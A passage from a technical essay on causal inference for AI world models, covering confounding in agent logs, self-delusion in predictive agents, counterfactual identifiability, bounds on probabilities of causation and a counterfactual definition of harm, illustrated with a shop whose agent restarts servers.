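Conditioning and intervening give the same answer when the model has data on the confounder. If the logs included the engineers' test, the model would learn that failing servers lose orders 40% of the time with a restart and 80% without one, and those rates would also hold if someone imposed either action. The two answers would also match if the engineers decided by coin flip, because restarted servers would then be no worse on average than the rest.

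*Counterfactual World Models* covers both cases with one condition, that the logged actions depend only on the model's observations and independent randomness. An autopilot that steers by the same camera images the model receives meets this condition even if a hidden current is pushing the boat, but a skipper who feels the current and steers against it violates it.

By the same reasoning, a language-model agent's logs could be better training data than an engineer's. The agent chooses its actions based on the text in its context and random sampling, so a predictor given all of that text has the same information the agent had. This would not hold if, for example, a human who could see the server room approved or blocked the agent's commands.

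The records must also contain the alternative actions. An autopilot that never turns hard provides no evidence about hard turns. If the engineers had restarted every failing server, no model could learn from the logs that failing servers lose orders 80% of the time when left running. *AnyGoal* (2026) points out that a model trained on such narrow behaviour may ignore the action, because the situation alone is enough to predict what comes next. The model would then predict the usual course of events whatever action an engineer wrote into the log.

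The shop can count how often each action appears in its logs, but *Counterfactual World Models* notes that logged data cannot confirm that the actions had no hidden reasons. Confirming this requires knowing how the actions were chosen. According to Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, there are no hidden reasons in fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot experiments, where the log captures everything the controller knew. This condition generally fails for models that learn from videos of people, which lack even a record of the action, so another model has to guess it.

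An agent can also produce suitable data itself. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that an agent's tool calls count as interventions as long as its choice is independent of whatever normally determines the variable it sets. The shop could arrange this by having the agent choose at random in a small share of cases where a mistake would do little harm.

Even a correct prediction of an intervention's effect doesn't establish what would have happened on one particular night, for the same reason as with the boat and its hidden current. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that continue a recorded drive with a different manoeuvre.

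### Learning from the model's own actions

To prevent self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues propose training with two kinds of error signal. The factual signal, used for observations, scores the model's prediction against what the environment then does. The signal for actions is counterfactual. The model predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction, and the environment responds to the model's action. But the model's penalty depends on how much probability it gave to the action the expert would have taken at that point. In the box game, the model's record now contains its own picks, half of which reveal a frog, so it learns that its picks don't indicate where the prize is.

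This method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and remains available during training. Recordings of the expert can't replace this. If the model opens box 2 in a game where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would happen next. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because it comes from a game with the prize in the other box. The problem would remain even if the shop had recordings of every possible game.

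In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested a remedy that needs no expert: training the model further on its own actions and their results. Their test game is a padlock with 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings for the other five change each game, and only the experts in the training games know them. These experts never flip a switch the wrong way, so the model learns to expect that the lock will open after its own guesses too.

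After further training, a measure of the gap between the model's predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games in which the model opened the lock barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no way to determine the five settings. However, its predictions now reflected that it was guessing, which is the improvement that matters to anyone relying on them. The expert games still helped, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock in just 0.05% of games.

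The same paper describes a second delusion, which concerns the player instead of the world. In a game of three card choices, three diamonds in a row always win, a heart at the start wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. So a model that imitates the winners will usually start with a heart, even though it could win every time with diamonds. Likewise, if the shop asked what would have happened if its agent had begun a difficult repair, a model might describe how the average engineer botches it.

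Further training helped here too. Two rounds of training on its own tic-tac-toe games raised a model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. Douglas and colleagues argue that larger models or more expert records would not remove either delusion, because even a perfect predictor of the training data would have both. But their experiments used small models and simple games, and they leave full-scale language models to future work.

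### Rewriting the past to explain the action

An edited action can also change what a model infers about earlier events. If the log is edited to show that the engineer left the server running, a model trained on the shop's logs can reasonably infer that the server was healthy, since only 20 of the 740 servers left running were failing. If the model can rewrite the whole evening, it may also remove the warnings that came before the restart. Reasoning from a changed event to a different past that would explain it is called backtracking.

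Setting a variable in a causal model affects only what lies downstream of it, as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes, so interventions exclude backtracking. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) contrasts the two as ways of fitting a changed event into such a model. An intervention keeps the background conditions and changes a causal law by replacing the equation for the action, while backtracking keeps all the laws and changes the background conditions.

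Backtracking is useful for diagnosis, such as finding out what would have had to be different for the agent to leave the server running. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) builds it into deep generative models on purpose. But backtracking is the wrong method for finding out what the restart caused, because it compares a server that may have been failing with one that was almost certainly healthy.

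In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, since revised), Gui and Toubia found this pattern when they used GPT-4o-mini to simulate grocery shoppers. They showed the model 40 products at 11 prices each, from zero to double the regular price, and asked it to fill in other details. At higher prices, the model also gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. Someone who has always paid a high price is in a different position from someone who faces a sudden increase. As the price rose, simulated demand first went up and then down, whereas demand among 991 people who took a similar survey fell as usual.

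Gui and Toubia attribute the error to ambiguous wording in the prompt. A statement that a product costs $4 can mean that someone set the price to $4 or that it happens to be $4, and the right answer depends on which is meant. When they told the models that the price was random, the error fell for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40. When the model was fine-tuned on the survey answers, making the same change to the wording in both training and testing lowered the error from 0.13 to 0.11.

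The shop could similarly tell its model that an outside order, not the engineer's test, kept the server running. Locking the earlier part of the log would stop the model from deleting warnings, but the model could still infer from the missing restart that the engineer had found the server healthy.

### How much context and practice help

These examples give the model very little information, and a defender of generative models could object that real logs run to thousands of lines. Ortega and colleagues agree that the problem shrinks when the observations reveal more about the hidden fact, and they expect it to be negligible in many practical domains.

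In the server case, the observations have to be very informative. Suppose the warnings in the log make it 95% likely that the server is failing. The true loss rates are then about 39% with a restart and 76% without one. But engineers rarely leave a failing server running, so a model that conditions on the absence of a restart lowers its estimate that the server was failing from 95% to 68%, and predicts a loss rate of 56% without one. The model now correctly predicts that a restart reduces the loss rate, but by less than half the true amount.

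Adding context can also make a model's simulations of people less accurate. Gui and Toubia found that demographic details made simulated shoppers more realistic, but beyond a certain point, adding more personal traits increased the error. When they specified the price of a competing product, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, which is not how most people shop.

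Even a long log may omit the decisive fact. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested language models on programming puzzles with a hidden variable. Reasoning models such as o4-mini solved almost all of them when the variable was revealed, but fewer than half when they had to infer it from an observed result. Newer models probably do better, but they too can only infer facts that the log contains some evidence of.

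The defender can also point out that developers now train agents extensively on their own actions. A related test suggests this helps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked language models to keep a running sum over many turns, and replaced some of their earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

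This test was closer to the delusion about the player, with past mistakes serving as evidence that whoever is writing makes mistakes. It did not test self-delusion directly, because the task had no hidden fact like the location of the prize. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the improvement, since the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Practice of this kind should help an agent most with its own actions, in settings like those it trained in. The shop is asking about an action nobody took, on a server whose condition nobody logged. A model learns about such cases largely from records of engineers who acted on what they saw. Practice on simulated servers would help if those servers failed in the same ways as the shop's, but starting to log the test results would probably be cheaper.

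## Why a perfect fit to the data can still give the wrong counterfactual

Suppose the shop starts logging its server tests, has the agent choose restarts at random for several years, and trains a model that reproduces every loss rate exactly. Confounding is no longer a problem, and the model correctly predicts the average effect of a restart, both overall and for failing and healthy servers separately. It can still be wrong about what the agent's action caused on the night the orders disappeared, and more data of the same kind won't correct that error.

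### What data can settle

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together determine its value uniquely. This means that every model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data perfectly implies the same value. If two such models imply different values, more data of the same kind cannot show which is right.

When restarts are assigned at random, the average effect is identifiable, because every model that fits the data gives loss rates of 16% with a restart and 20% without one. But the data generally can't identify what would have happened on a particular night, because we observe only one of each night's two potential outcomes, and models that fit equally well can pair them differently.

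By the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved, data from one rung of the ladder of causation almost never determine the answers to questions on a higher rung. "Almost never" means that if someone drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, there would be zero probability that every model matching it on the lower rung also matched it on the higher one. Even a complete set of perfect experiments therefore usually leaves some counterfactual questions unanswered.

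Experiments can sometimes settle every counterfactual. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a fair coin sets X and Y copies X, so Y has no unexplained variation that different models could account for in different ways. The theorem also doesn't make causal inference impossible. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that some of the field's best-known results show what follows from data combined with minimal assumptions. But those assumptions have to come from outside the data, and neither more data nor more computing power can replace them.

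The problem can also arise without randomness. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies deterministic models that produce the same whole recorded history but predict different results from an intervention.

### Two models and one dataset

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman illustrate the problem with two very simple models. In both, a coin flip sets T to 0 or 1, and a hidden number U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The models differ only in how they produce the outcome Y when T is 0:

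| | Y when T = 1 | Y when T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift model | U | U − 1 |
| Mirror model | U | −U |

In both models, Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when T is 1, and anywhere between −1 and 0 when T is 0, so the two models generate identical data.

Now suppose T was 0 and Y was −0.2. What would Y have been if T had been 1? In the shift model, U must have been 0.8, so Y would have been 0.8. In the mirror model, U must have been 0.2, so Y would have been 0.2.

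This disagreement arises without any of the usual difficulties. The analyst knows the causal graph (the diagram of what causes what), which here has a single arrow from T to Y. The coin flip rules out confounding, and the analyst can have unlimited data. Running an experiment wouldn't help, because the coin flip already makes this a randomized experiment. Both models even give the same average effect, with Y rising by 1 when T changes from 0 to 1. But the increase is exactly 1 every time in the shift model, while it can be anything from 0 to 2 in the mirror model.

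A deep structural causal model trained on this dataset could learn either of the two, and it would score just as well in training if it learned the wrong one.

### Assuming that cases keep their rank

The shift model keeps cases in the same order, so the case with the highest Y when T is 0 would also have the highest Y if T were 1. The mirror model reverses the order. An analyst with a reason to rule out reversals could therefore conclude that the answer is 0.8.

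Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove a general version of this result, which they credit to earlier work by Lu and colleagues. It applies when a single hidden number and the action together determine a single continuous outcome. Raising the hidden number must always raise the outcome, whatever the action, or always lower it. Such a mechanism is monotone in the noise. The counterfactual is then the outcome at the same percentile:

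y′ = F₁⁻¹(F₀(y))

F₀(y) is the share of cases with an outcome of at most y under the actual action, and F₁⁻¹ gives the outcome at that percentile under the alternative. In the example, −0.2 is at the 80th percentile of the values between −1 and 0, and the 80th percentile of the values between 0 and 1 is 0.8.

In the special case of additive noise, the hidden factor adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the action. The correction for the boat's hidden current relied on this kind of assumption.

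The data in the example can't confirm the assumption, because the mirror model fits them too. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the system. If traffic is the only hidden influence on a server's response time, a busier night will probably be slower with or without a restart. But if a restart clears a fault that makes some nights very slow, those nights could become the fastest, which would change the order of the nights.

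The result also doesn't apply to whether the shop lost orders. That outcome is either yes or no, so all the nights with a loss are tied, and their rank doesn't show how close each one came to avoiding a loss.

### Several hidden factors

An incident log or a video depends on many hidden factors, which a causal model represents as noise. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that when this noise has two or more dimensions, a good fit to the data isn't enough to identify counterfactuals in general. For any such model, they construct another that fits equally well but gives different counterfactuals.

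Suppose the noise consists of two independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. Plotted as points, the draws form a round cloud that looks the same however it is rotated. The rival model rotates the cloud for some actions but not others, and otherwise works like the original. The rotation preserves the distribution of outcomes under each action but changes how outcomes under different actions are paired.

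For example, suppose a model describes each night by its response time and number of errors, both measured relative to the average. In the original model, these equal the two noise values (u₁, u₂) whether or not the agent restarts the server, so a restart has no effect. The rival model also gives (u₁, u₂) without a restart, but with one it rotates them a quarter turn to (−u₂, u₁). If a night without a restart came out at (1, 0), slow but with an average number of errors, the original model predicts that a restart would have made no difference. The rival predicts (0, 1), a night of average speed with more errors than average.

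Rotating the noise by any other angle gives another rival model. The only exception is a model whose outcome doesn't change when the noise is rotated, and such a model needs only one hidden number. Assuming bell-curve noise doesn't limit the argument, because an analyst can rewrite other noise distributions in terms of a bell curve.

### Training a rival on purpose

Proving identifiability for each new set of assumptions is laborious, and an engineer may be able to tolerate a small error anyway. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman therefore propose measuring how much counterfactuals can differ between models that fit the data equally well. The engineer trains one model in the usual way, then trains a second to fit the data just as well while making its counterfactuals differ as much as possible from the first model's. The largest difference she finds is an estimate of how wrong the first model's counterfactuals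 could be.

One test used a simulation in which the thickness of a handwritten digit affects its brightness through a monotone mechanism. The rival model's fit got worse as soon as it was pushed to give different counterfactuals, as it should when only one answer fits the data.

Another test used a two-dimensional outcome generated by a random neural network. The rival model kept fitting the data well until the disagreement reached about 1, on a scale where 1 is the average squared difference that changing the cause makes to the outcome. So a model that fits the data well could be about as wrong as assuming that changing the cause does nothing.

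This kind of search can miss rival models, so failing to find one is some evidence that the answer is identifiable, but not proof. Training was unstable when the goal was simply to maximize disagreement, so the researchers set a series of target levels of disagreement instead. The search also covers only models that satisfy the engineer's assumptions, so it can't reveal that they are false.

The shop would find the method hard to use with a large language model, because it would have to train a rival that predicts text equally well. Fine-tuning a copy might be affordable. Asking several commercial models the same question would be easier, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence. Nobody trained them to disagree, and they learned from similar text, so they could all share the same unstated assumption.

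### Other ways to restore identifiability

*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) shows how to identify counterfactuals without monotonicity in one setting. Under each action, every outcome must correspond to exactly one value of the noise. There must also be a covariate, a measured background factor, that accounts for any confounding and is strongly related to the noise. If the outcome has d dimensions, the covariate must distinguish at least d + 1 groups whose noise distributions differ enough. Multiple groups help because a rotation that leaves one round cloud of noise values unchanged will usually change a set of clouds with different shapes or positions.

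De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested this approach on ellipses. Two hidden numbers set the shape of an ellipse, the action sets the angle, and the outcome is the point at that angle. A model that gets the counterfactuals right can draw the whole ellipse from one observed point. The average error was about 1% with a suitable covariate and 607% without one.

Their own method works without the covariate. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving everything as short a distance as possible. This provides a version of monotonicity for several dimensions. For any two noise values u₁ and u₂, the outcomes f(u₁) and f(u₂) must satisfy:

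(f(u₁) − f(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0

Shifting the noise in one direction never shifts the outcome in the opposite direction. This method had an error of 0.76% on the ellipses without a covariate.

The proof requires a known causal graph with no hidden confounding, noise with as many dimensions as the outcome, and outcomes that vary continuously without gaps. It also assumes that the real mechanism is an optimal transport map, though there is often no physical reason to expect this. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) adds that the answer can depend on the analyst's choice of noise distribution. This choice is a further assumption because nobody observes the noise.

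De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also generated chest X-rays of, for example, the same patient at a different age. There are no true counterfactual X-rays to compare these with, so they checked other properties, such as whether the image showed the requested change and whether undoing the change restored the original. Their method did well overall, but they warn that passing such checks is not evidence of causal validity.

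These guarantees don't carry over to a model that someone else trained for another purpose. An engineer might take a ready-made image generator, run it backwards from a picture to noise, then run it forwards with a changed description. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish this backward step, which they call inversion, from abduction in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*. Abduction infers the noise of a declared causal model, so it has whatever guarantees that model's assumptions provide. Inversion only finds some input that reproduces the picture. For a brain scan, that input mixes the patient's anatomy with the scanner's settings and the depth of the slice, and nothing ensures that it still represents the same things when the description changes.

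*Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) considers systems in which the direction of a hidden influence depends on the situation. The same small nudge may push an object left or right depending on where a robot touches it. The paper allows such reversals, but has to rule out rival models that reverse the noise in only some situations. In its example, one model sets Y = U when X is positive and Y = −U when X is negative, while another always sets Y = U. If U is symmetric around zero, both models produce the same distribution of data. But if we observe X = 1 and Y = y, the first model implies that Y would have been −y had X been −1, while the second implies that Y would still have been y.

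They solve this by assuming that models which fit the data equally well never relabel the noise differently in different situations. This restores identifiability, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the data in their example can't show whether the assumption holds. On a simulated door, their method correctly predicted the success or failure of every altered attempt. On a simulated pushing task with fewer reversals, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple linear model.

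De Brouwer (2022), in *Deep Counterfactual Estimation with Categorical Background Variables*, assumes that the main hidden cause is one of a few categories, such as the stage of a disease. The shop's problem resembles this, since each server is either failing or healthy. If the categories lead to clearly different outcomes, the observed outcome reveals the category, and a model for that category can then approximate the counterfactual. But the proof doesn't cover a choice between restarting a server and not restarting it. It needs treatments that vary continuously, like a drug dose, so that the analyst can follow each category from one dose to the next without mixing them up. Both failing and healthy servers can also lose orders, so a loss doesn't reveal which kind of server it was.

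### Testing an assumption with background data

Most of these assumptions can't be tested from actions and outcomes alone. Braun and colleagues show that a covariate can make some of them testable if it is related to the outcome only through the hidden cause. In a simulation with a two-dimensional outcome, any counterfactual was possible without such a covariate. Two counterfactuals remained possible when the covariate divided the cases into two groups, and only one when it divided them into four.

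They applied the idea to a trial that randomly assigned people with HIV to take the drug zidovudine either alone or with didanosine. The outcomes were the counts of two kinds of immune cell, CD4 and CD8, after 20 weeks. The covariate was each patient's counts before treatment, which were used to divide the patients into nine groups.

Braun and colleagues compared three rules for predicting how a patient on one treatment would have fared on the other. The first preserves patients' ranks in CD4 count, then their ranks in CD8 count among patients with the same CD4 count. The second reverses the order, and the third uses optimal transport. Each rule converts a patient's outcome into an estimate of their hidden immune status. Because the trial assigned treatments at random, patients in the same group should have the same distribution of hidden status on both treatments. If the distribution of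 estimates differs between treatments, the rule is wrong.

All three rules passed the test. A fourth, which used a mirror image of the hidden status in one treatment group, failed with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Without the covariate, it would have fitted the data just as well as the others. The researchers then rotated the hidden status by various angles. The test did not detect rotations of up to 10 degrees but clearly rejected those of 30 degrees or more.

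The test can therefore eliminate badly wrong rules, but not choose among similar ones. The three rules that passed usually gave similar predictions, but for a few patients with high CD4 and low CD8 counts, one predicted that the added drug would lower CD8 and another predicted that it would raise it. The test is also reliable only if a patient's earlier counts are related to the later ones solely through the hidden immune status. Otherwise, a correct rule could fail or a wrong one could pass.

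### Averaging over possible causal graphs

All the methods so far assume that the analyst knows what causes what. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It trains a neural network on many simulated worlds in which the true counterfactuals are known. Given a dataset, one case and an alternative action, the network then returns a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. This is called amortised prediction, because the network does most of the computation during training.

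When several causal graphs fit the data, a range of counterfactual estimates reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. Suppose server load and error messages rise together. Lowering the load would have prevented some of the errors if load causes errors, but not if errors cause load because customers keep retrying. Sometimes the data fit both explanations equally well, and the network should then give weight to both.

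However, the weights depend partly on how often each kind of graph appeared in the simulated worlds, which the designers chose. When the data can't distinguish between two graphs, a 70% probability for one of them reflects that choice as much as anything about the servers. The method also assumes that noise is additive and that the dataset includes every relevant variable.

The method had the lowest average error on six of seven test datasets. But on one of those six, its error was 1.20, only slightly lower than the 1.37 from assuming that the outcome would not have changed.

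### Text, software and societies

Text fits these assumptions badly. Words are discrete and have no natural order, so percentiles and smooth distributions don't apply directly. An analyst could turn a log into a list of numbers, but would then be assuming that hidden factors act monotonically on those numbers, which is hard to justify. Many different situations can also produce the same log, so the log doesn't correspond to a single value of the noise. Researchers who study word choices therefore use other conventions, such as the Gumbel-max model.

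Software is more promising because engineers often have the code, so they don't need to learn the mechanism from data. If they recorded the code's inputs, they can run it again. Bareinboim and colleagues note that someone who knows the mechanisms can compute the counterfactual. The hard parts are the ones the engineers didn't write or record, such as hardware faults, the timing of messages and the behaviour of customers. Monotonicity often fails here too. More traffic usually slows a service, but past a certain point it may trigger extra servers and speed the service up.

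The shop could use error counts from before an incident as Braun and colleagues used earlier cell counts. This would work only if the server's hidden condition were the only link between the counts and the loss. If a high count also set off an alarm that brought in an engineer, the test could be misleading.

These proofs assume unlimited data on comparable cases, which a society can't provide. A country that adopts an AI system in a given year is a single case. People also influence one another, so one person's outcome is part of another's circumstances. The assumption that people keep their ranks also implies that whoever earns most without a new technology would earn most with it, but new technologies often change who prospers.

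Language models learn from more than bare data. Their training text includes explanations by engineers who knew how restarts lose orders, which is the kind of outside knowledge the hierarchy theorem calls for. This may be the best argument for using them. But a model that draws on such explanations also takes on their assumptions, and a user who sees only the final answer can't tell which assumptions those were or whether they hold for the shop's servers.

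### The range of answers for the restart

When no assumption is convincing, an analyst can calculate the whole range of answers that fit the data. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive such ranges. For the shop, the relevant quantity is the chance that a restart causes a loss that would not otherwise have occurred, which is the probability that Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. If r is the loss rate with a restart and n is the loss rate without one, both measured with randomised restarts, then:

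max(0, r − n) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0) ≤ min(r, 1 − n)

The chance that a night would end in a loss with a restart but not without one can't exceed the share of nights that end in a loss with a restart, or the share that end without a loss when the server is left running. If restarts raise the loss rate overall, this chance must be at least as large as the increase.

With r = 0.16 and n = 0.20, the chance lies between 0 and 0.16. The trial alone is therefore compatible with restarts causing none of the losses that follow them, all of them, or any share in between.

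Recording the servers' health during the trial narrows the range. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower limits from covariates. In the shop's case, the engineers can apply the formula to each kind of server and average the results:

| Condition of the server | Loss rate with a restart | Loss rate without a restart | Chance that a restart causes a loss |
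|---|---|---|---|
| Failing (20% of cases) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Healthy (80% of cases) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| All servers | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

The lower limit is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the upper limit is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.12. Dividing both limits by 0.16, the chance of a loss after a restart, gives a probability of necessity between 0.25 and 0.75.

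The earlier calculation for this restart gave 25%, the lowest value the data allow. It assumed, for convenience, that the shop loses orders whenever a random number u is below the loss rate. Suppose that rule still applies with a restart, but that without one the shop loses orders when u is above 0.20 for a failing server and above 0.95 for a healthy one. Every loss rate stays the same, but the probability of necessity rises to 75%. Under the legal standard of "more probable than not", the restart counts as the cause of the loss under the second rule but not under the first.

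A formula from epidemiology doesn't resolve this. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, the probability of necessity is exactly 1 − n/r if the action never prevents the outcome. Courts have often held a defendant responsible when r is more than twice n, which makes this probability greater than one half. For the shop's servers as a whole, the formula gives −25%, which is impossible, so restarts must sometimes save orders. Without the assumption that the action never prevents the outcome, the formula still gives a lower limit. A ratio r/n above 2 therefore shows that the action was probably necessary, but a ratio below 2 doesn't show that it was probably unnecessary. For the restarts, the ratio is only 0.8, yet the probability of necessity could be as high as 75%.

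Tian and Pearl also show that combining different kinds of data can narrow the range. In the years before the agent, engineers chose which servers to restart, and the shop lost orders on 13.2% of nights. The trial shows that restarting every server would have raised this to 16%. The extra losses could only have come from nights when the engineers left the server running. So on at least 2.8% of nights, a restart would have destroyed orders that otherwise survived. This raises the lower limit from 0 to 0.028, even if nobody recorded the servers' health.

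*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends these methods by deriving narrower ranges when an analyst knows only part of the causal graph. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for more than two actions or outcomes, which the shop would need to include calling an engineer as a third option.

A generative model that outputs one number within the range has added an assumption, even if nobody chose it. Suppose a model correctly infers from the incident log a 50% chance that the server was failing. It then generates many new versions of the night without a restart. The orders survive in 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 95% = 57.5% of them, so the model outputs that the restart was probably to blame.

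The model writes each new version from scratch, which assumes that, among servers in the same condition, those that lose orders after a restart are no more likely than others to lose them without one. This could be right if a restart loses orders by cutting off customers in the middle of a purchase, while a server left running loses them through disk errors unrelated to those customers. But if heavy traffic causes both kinds of loss, the true figure is lower, and the shop's data fit that explanation equally well.

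The shop could learn more if it had the server's test result for that night. For a failing server, the probability of necessity is at most 0.20/0.40, or 50%. For a healthy one, it is at least 0.05/0.10, also 50%. The test would therefore show whether the probability is at or below the 50% legal threshold, or at or above it, without any assumption about how the two outcomes are paired.

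## Measuring harm against what would have happened

A customer whose order disappeared may ask whether the restart caused the loss, whether the agent harmed her, and how badly. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* separates whether someone suffered harm from who is responsible for it, and lists three answers to the first question. On the temporal account, people suffer harm if they are worse off than before; on the non-comparative account, if they are badly off; and on the counterfactual account, if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been.

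If the server would have lost the order anyway, the customer was harmed on the temporal account but not on the counterfactual one. The counterfactual account is therefore useful for separating an agent's effects from bad luck, but it depends on an outcome that nobody observed.

### A formula for harm

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula. They describe how well off a person is by a utility U, a number that is higher for outcomes the person prefers. If the agent took action a and the outcome was y, Richens and colleagues define the harm relative to a default action ā, here in a simplified form, as:

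harm(a, y) = Σ_y* P(Y(ā) = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Y(ā) is the potential outcome under the default, and y* ranges over its possible values. The probability is conditioned on the actual outcome, as in Pearl's abduction step. The maximum removes the possibilities in which the person would have been no better off under the default. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

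Suppose the shop's utility is 1 on a night without lost orders and 0 on a night with lost orders, and the default is to leave the server running. If orders are lost after a restart, the harm of the restart is its probability of necessity, which is between 25% and 75% based on the shop's data. Before the agent acts, the expected harm is the chance that a restart will cause a loss, which is between 4% and 12%.

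Expected harm and benefit are related to the average effect of an action:

expected U(a) − expected U(ā) = expected benefit − expected harm

A restart raises the chance of a night without losses by four percentage points. If it does harm on 4% of nights, it must do good on 8%, and if it does harm on 12%, it must do good on 16%. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between these cases, because only the difference affects its choice. Richens and colleagues therefore propose a harm-penalised utility:

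V = U − λ × harm

The agent now accepts an extra unit of expected harm only in return for more than 1 + λ units of expected benefit. With λ = 0.5, a restart that does harm on 4% of nights incurs a two-point penalty, less than the four points it gains. If it does harm on 12% of nights, the penalty is six points and the agent leaves the server running. Both harm rates fit all of the shop's data, so the agent's choice depends on which causal model it uses.

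Penalising harm differs from avoiding risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into one of $2,000.

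An assistant that penalises variance never makes the free $10 trade, however strong the penalty. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because its objective doesn't distinguish the market's swings from the effects of its own actions. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade only if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20. The formula doesn't specify how large λ should be.

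### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The main example that Richens and colleagues use is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction that doctors can't foresee. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, but they affect different patients:

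| Patients out of 100 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would live with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Live because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Would die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 kills ten patients who would have lived. The figure of ten assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who wouldn't. If only patients who wouldn't have recovered had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm nobody either.

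Suppose an engineer trains a generative model on a large trial that recorded who received which treatment and who survived. The model learns the survival rates perfectly: 50% without treatment and 80% with either treatment. These rates are compatible with anything from 0 to 20 harmed patients per 100 for either treatment, so the model cannot learn from the data that the treatments differ in how many patients they harm.

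If the model writes each untreated history from scratch, as in the restart example, half of the patients who died under each treatment would survive in these histories. The model would then attribute ten deaths in 100 to each treatment, which is correct only for treatment 2.

The model could do better with richer records. A chart that describes an allergic reaction is evidence that the drug killed the patient, and a language model trained on medical texts could recognise the signs. But it would still need to estimate whether that patient would have survived the disease without the drug, and the trial offers no way to check that estimate.

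### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to five randomised trials, that predicts how much a daily dose improves symptoms. In this model, the average improvement rises with the dose up to a point and then falls, and the strength of the response varies randomly. They measured harm relative to a dose of zero.

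The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Patients could avoid half of the expected harm by giving up 0.2% of the average improvement, and 90% of it by giving up 2%.

These are large reductions in a very small quantity. With the published parameters, the formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at the 19.3 mg dose, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. That is why λ has to be so large to change the dose noticeably.

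The result also depends on an assumption that the trials can't test. The model gives each patient the same background noise with and without the drug, so the noise cancels out of the comparison. If the noise were independent in the two cases, many more patients would seem to have been better off without the drug. Random effects in a meta-analysis usually describe differences between trials, which may be a poor guide to differences between patients. The study shows that two doses with nearly equal average effects can differ greatly in modelled harm, but doctors would need better evidence about individual responses before lowering a dose for this reason.

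### Harmful policies after the environment changes

Perhaps an agent could learn to avoid harm from ordinary feedback, if doctors gave lower ratings to deaths after treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that no such scheme works in every environment. The theorem relies on these premises:

1. A structural causal model describes the environment, there are no hidden confounders, and the analyst measures harm relative to a fixed default action.
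2. There are at least two other actions, and the outcome matters to the user. For any two of these three actions, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other.
3. The agent maximises the average of a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Expected utility, ordinary rewards and human ratings all fit this description. Richens and colleagues call such objectives factual.
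4. The way actions produce outcomes can change arbitrarily. The agent may retrain after the change, but its scoring rule stays the same.
5. The agent can't simply choose the default. In the proof, it chooses between the two other actions, or between one of them and a random mixture of the other with the default.

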